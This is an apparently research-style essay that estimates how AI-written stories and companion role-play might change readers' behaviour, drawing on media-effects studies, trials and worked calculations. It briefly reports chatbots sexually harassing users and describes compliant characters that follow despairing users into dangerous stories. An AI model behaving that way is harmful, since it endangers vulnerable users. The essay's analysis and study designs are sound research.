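Detecting those moments is harder in fiction because characters often talk about death. Suppose the user is in real danger in 1,000 of every million conversations, and a detector catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 900 people in danger and almost 50,000 who are just telling a story. Those false alarms are a minor nuisance if the character only steps out of the story to ask whether the user is all right, but a serious problem if the company calls the user's parents or the police.

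Other interventions have drawbacks too. In 2023, Replika restricted erotic role-play after reports that its chatbots were sexually harassing users. De Freitas and colleagues found that many users then wrote about the change as if they had lost a partner, and that their posts became more negative. A company that has encouraged people to become attached to a character can hurt them by changing it, which is a good reason to test restrictions before releasing the character.

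Voinea and colleagues recommend reminders that the character is fictional, tools that show users how much time they spend, and limits on memory and other features that increase attachment. If serious harm continues despite these measures, they think a company may have to withdraw the product. That decision would depend on how many people the product harms and how many it helps, and nobody has a good estimate of either number.

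## Which of these effects should carry over to AI stories?

Effects that need only a story and one reader should carry over to AI fiction, probably at about the same modest strength as in films and broadcasts, but effects that depend on other people having seen the same story should be weaker. This is mostly inference, because there seem to be no experiments on what people do in the weeks after an AI tells them a story.

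La Ferrara (2015), in *Mass Media and Social Change*, groups the effects of entertainment into three channels: the information a program gives, the role models and preferences it offers, and the time it takes up. A chatbot can affect someone who is alone through all three, but it can't easily give them neighbors who followed the same story.

| Mechanism | Do AI stories supply its conditions more or less than broadcast fiction? | How good is the evidence? |
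|---|---|---|
| Absorption | About the same for a finished story, perhaps more at first in role-play | Fair for short stories, poor for any link to behavior |
| Identification | More, since the reader can be the main character | Weak, because making choices has rarely increased it |
| Learning from characters | More closely fitted to the reader, who can also avoid bad outcomes | Good for some dramas, missing for AI stories |
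| Norms | Much less, since nobody else has seen the story | Mixed for dramas, missing for AI stories |
| Ease of recall | More repetition for one reader, less talk and news coverage | Indirect for dramas, missing for AI stories |
| Displaced time | More, since the story is always available and need not end | Good for violent films, and one good trial of AI used mostly for work |
| Spread through peers | Less, unless people share their chats | Weak for dramas, missing for AI stories |

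### Where AI stories seem to have the advantage

A long role-play gives a character far more time with one person than a film does, but people may tire of it. In the four-week trials by Kirk and colleagues, people at first rated models that sought a relationship 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than models that avoided one. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Letting the model remember earlier conversations didn't change how engaging people found it. These conversations were about personal matters or politics, not stories, but the results are a reason to doubt that a character who knows the user's life will stay gripping for months.

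What readers learn from characters depends on what happens to those characters. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) cites studies in which AI-written stories had little plot variety and tended to end happily. If characters who drive home drunk usually arrive safely, readers could come to think the risk is small. Users can also rewrite any scene that ends badly, which soap opera viewers can't do. But a reader who wonders how the heroine found a clinic can ask her.

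Displaced time is the effect with the best new evidence. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 American ChatGPT users who were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned participants to give up the assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than 30 of them. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations (SD) and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked the AI.

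About 84 percent of these people used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. The trial shows that AI can displace human contact even among such users, but it didn't test what giving up AI stories would do.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a setting closer to fiction, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But all of these measures came from that one survey, so people who were already unhappy and had few friends may have used chatbots more as a result. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were also less likely to answer the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this, but the sample may still be missing many heavy users who are doing well.

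Displacement can be helpful or harmful, depending on what the story replaces. Violent films prevented assaults by keeping young men out of bars, and an AI story on a Saturday night could do the same, but it could also replace dinner with a friend.

### A story that nobody else has heard

An experiment in Mexico shows how much a shared audience can matter. In 2013, a researcher working with UNESCO made an audio soap opera for San Bartolomé Quialana, a village of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca. In the story, a loving husband gradually becomes violent toward his wife. The village loudspeaker broadcast all four episodes in one evening, but hills kept the sound from part of the village. In that part, randomly chosen households got the soap opera on a CD and listened at home, thinking it was an exclusive preview. Within reach of the loudspeaker, randomly chosen households were invited to listen together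 in a cafeteria.

A survey of 340 people over the next few days found no clear effect of the CD. People invited to the cafeteria were 20 percentage points more likely than the CD group to sign a petition for a support group against such violence. They were also much more likely to think their neighbors saw the violence as a serious problem. Only about a quarter of the invited households went to the cafeteria, but others could hear the broadcast from home and would have known that their neighbors could too.

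One weakness of the design is that who could hear the loudspeaker depended on the hills rather than on chance. The study also covered only one village and used less than an hour of drama. Still, the soap opera told listeners that the people of Quialana believed beating women was wrong, and hearing this had no effect on the CD group. A chatbot character who insists that everyone in town agrees with her may also fail to persuade users.

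Evidence from Uganda supports the same conclusion. Green et al. found that a drama campaign there made villagers less inclined to punish people who reported violence against women, and that the violence fell sharply. Thousands of unrelated private stories probably could not have changed what villagers expected from one another.

Private stories should also spread less between friends. Felton points out that *13 Reasons Why* could reach a girl who never watched it through a friend who did, while a role-play has no premiere for a whole school to discuss. But *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* notes that young people share their Character.AI characters and funny conversations on TikTok. And a teenager who harms herself after a chat could influence a friend just as easily as one who does so after watching a series.

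But private stories also have advantages that broadcasts lack. Felton's results support the idea that people copy those they see as similar to themselves. A chatbot can give each reader a heroine who shares their age, job and troubles, whereas a series gives every viewer the same one. This may be part of why The As-If Machine's stories made distant risks feel closer. A chatbot's character can also reply when the reader objects, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that political conversations persuaded people more than single messages did.

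Chatbot use can also last much longer than a story usually does. Of the 439 people in Zhang and colleagues' second survey, 331 were still using chatbots a year after the first survey. But the pull of these characters is easy to exaggerate. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes the three-week trial that compared a companion chatbot with word games. A month after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

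If both sides of this argument are right, AI stories should influence private decisions more than public ones. People can take an HIV test without anyone else's approval, and a story written for one nervous 20-year-old might prompt that decision as effectively as *MTV Shuga* did. Speaking up at a village meeting, as listeners to *New Dawn* did in Rwanda, is easier when everyone there has heard the same program.

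### One model, millions of readers

Private stories could still push people in the same direction if a few models write most of them. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The 11,800 stories used local names and symbols, but most followed the same plot, in which someone who lives in or returns to a small town settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organizing a community event.

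Stronger models than GPT-4o mini have a similar problem. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with human stories from a Reddit writing forum. The models' stories resembled one another more than the human ones did, and the most advanced models in particular converged on a generic plot. Telling the models what to avoid or increasing the randomness of their output helped little. Switching to another company's model may not help much either, since *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites work in which different models independently reused the same narrative moves.

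Brazil's novelas show why this could matter, because births fell even though nobody had meant the plots to promote family planning. A model that often writes about characters returning to their home towns could also influence readers without anyone intending it. If that habit shifted 10 million readers by only 0.01 SD toward something 5 percent of people already do, about 10,000 more of them would do it. An experiment would need roughly 157,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a shift that small.

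But a reader of an AI story has no idea that a million strangers got nearly the same ending, whereas villagers in Quialana knew that their neighbors had heard the soap opera. Similar stories could therefore reach as many people as a broadcast without signaling a norm, at least until enough readers had changed their behavior for others to notice.

The evidence on sameness also comes mostly from stories that models wrote from short prompts. Someone who has spent months steering a mafia romance has probably moved it far from the small town.

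### A worked estimate

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 adults in a town would give blood this year without reading any story. Assume that people's tendencies to give blood follow a bell curve, and that everyone above a certain threshold gives. For 5 percent to be above it, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above the average.

Now everyone gets a story that raises their tendency by 0.112 SD, the average effect in the field experiments that Rahmani and colleagues pooled. The threshold is then 1.533 SD above the new average, so 6.3 percent of people are past it.

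| Assumed effect of the story | Shift (SD) | Donors per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 0 | 50 |
| Field experiments, low end of the interval | −0.080 | 42 |
| Field experiments, average | 0.112 | 63 |
| Field experiments, high end of the interval | 0.303 | 90 |
| Laboratory experiments, average | 0.322 | 93 |

So the best guess is 13 extra donors per 1,000 people, but the field experiments are consistent with anything from 8 fewer to 40 more. The laboratory average implies 43 more.

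These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The experiments used films, television and radio, and mostly measured attitudes, beliefs and intentions. The calculation also assumes that the story shifts everyone equally. The same average shift of 0.112 SD could produce a different number of donors if the effect were uneven. If the story shifted a random tenth of the town by 1.12 SD and no one else, there would be 75 donors per 1,000 people instead of 63. If it shifted only the 50 people who already gave blood, by 2.24 SD each, there would still be 50 donors.

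Adding the effects of AI on attitudes to this estimate would be a mistake. On satellite security, the As-If Machine did 0.54 SD better than an expert-written story. Adding that to 0.112 gives 0.652 SD, which would put about 160 people per 1,000 past the threshold. But Ashkinaze and colleagues measured attitudes online, minutes after people had finished writing, so their result is closer to the laboratory experiments than to the field ones. Their other topic, science funding, produced only 0.16 SD. Opinion about satellites also differs from willingness to act, so an SD of one can't be added to an SD of the other. In the British petition experiments, the approaches that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures.

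### Rare harms

The same arithmetic gives implausibly large estimates for rare events. If 5 in 100,000 teenagers would die by suicide in a year, a shift of 0.112 SD toward suicide would raise that to 7.9, an increase of 58 percent. Even the disputed estimates for *13 Reasons Why* are far below that. The calculation depends on the extreme tail of the bell curve, and nobody knows whether real tendencies follow the curve that far out. We also can't predict how a despairing 15-year-old will respond to a story about death from an average effect on attitudes to vaccination or immigrants.

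AI fiction adds another complication because the story follows the user's mood. Suppose a million users each get one story, 10,000 of the users are vulnerable, and 10,000 of the stories would be dangerous for a vulnerable person. If the stories were assigned at random, about 100 vulnerable users would get a dangerous one. But people in despair tend to write about despair, and a compliant character goes along with it. If half of the dangerous stories went to vulnerable users, 5,000 of them would get one. In both cases, an audit of randomly chosen stories would find that about 1 percent were dangerous for a vulnerable person.

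A character that answers back could also protect people. Unlike a film, a chatbot may be able to notice that a user is in danger, stop the story and offer help. An average over all users would hide both the harm and the protection, particularly if they canceled out.

### Measuring a story that has no release date

Felton writes that an interrupted time series works best when a whole group is exposed at once, as American teenagers were when Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*. People start AI stories individually and at different times, so there is no jump for an analyst to find.

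The method can give wrong results even when the date is clear. Felton cites a check by Baicker and Svoronos, who applied the method to data from a randomized experiment on health insurance in Oregon and found large, statistically significant effects in the wrong direction.

When a company suddenly changes its rules, researchers can compare behavior before and after that date. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, compiled 30 cases in which a company withdrew or altered an AI companion, including Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors. For 19 cases, they could run an interrupted time series on about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to control for wider trends. After a typical change, the odds that a post contained anxious language rose by 10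 percent. The odds of suicidal language rose by an estimated 12 percent, with an uncertainty interval from a 1 percent fall to a 25 percent rise.

These figures measure what people wrote, and the mix of people writing changes at such moments. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) reports that users' posts rose from 93 a day to 374 after Replika removed erotic role-play. If the most upset users post the most, the average post will become more distressed even if nobody's mental health has worsened. Do and colleagues also included most changes only if users were known to have reacted badly, so the average looks worse than it would for a random product update.

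A deeper problem with using a ban to measure the effect of the stories is that distress in the two weeks after a character disappears doesn't show whether the character had been doing harm or good, just as a headache after giving up coffee doesn't show whether coffee was bad for you. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes users who lost a way of coping because of age limits. A useful study would have to continue for many months, until the shock of the loss had passed.

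18-year-olds can serve as a comparison group for studying limits on minors, but only if the younger users really leave. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes Character.AI's age checks as weak. Australia's ban on social media for under-16s gives an idea of how many users might stay. In a survey of 507 Australian teenagers in March and April 2026, summarized by the Becker Friedman Institute, only about 27 percent of the banned 14- and 15-year-olds complied. If the same share obeyed Character.AI's limit, and leaving cut some harm by 20 percent among those who obeyed, that harm would fall by only about 5 percent among all the banned users.

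When companies won't cooperate, researchers can instead match new users with similar people who haven't started, as Yuan and colleagues did with Reddit posts.

Randomization would be far better, and private stories make it easier in one respect, because users are less likely to discover that their versions differ. If Netflix had given half the students in a school a gentler ending, they would have found out by talking to each other. A platform can vary each user's story separately, and most users will never find out. Kirk and colleagues randomized how relationship-seeking the model was, what people talked about and whether the model remembered them. A story platform could randomly vary how often characters step out of the fiction, or whether reckless choices in the plot have consequences. To detect a change from 5 to 6.3 percent in the rate of some behavior, it would need about 5,000 people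 in each group.

At a yearly suicide rate of 5 in 100,000, a trial would need about 1.6 million people in each group for a year to detect a 50 percent increase. No company should run a trial of a feature it suspects of killing people, either. But companies often introduce safety features gradually, so they could choose by lottery which users get them first and then compare emergency visits between the early and late groups, with users' consent and proper privacy protections.

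A trial of features can't show how reading AI stories compares with not reading them. To test that, researchers could repeat Zhao and colleagues' experiment with people who role-play every day, ideally for longer than two weeks. The effect of a shared audience would be easier to test. Researchers could give several hundred students the same AI-written story, tell each student in one half that it was written for them alone, tell the other half that everyone in their year is reading it, and compare how many in each group sign the petition.
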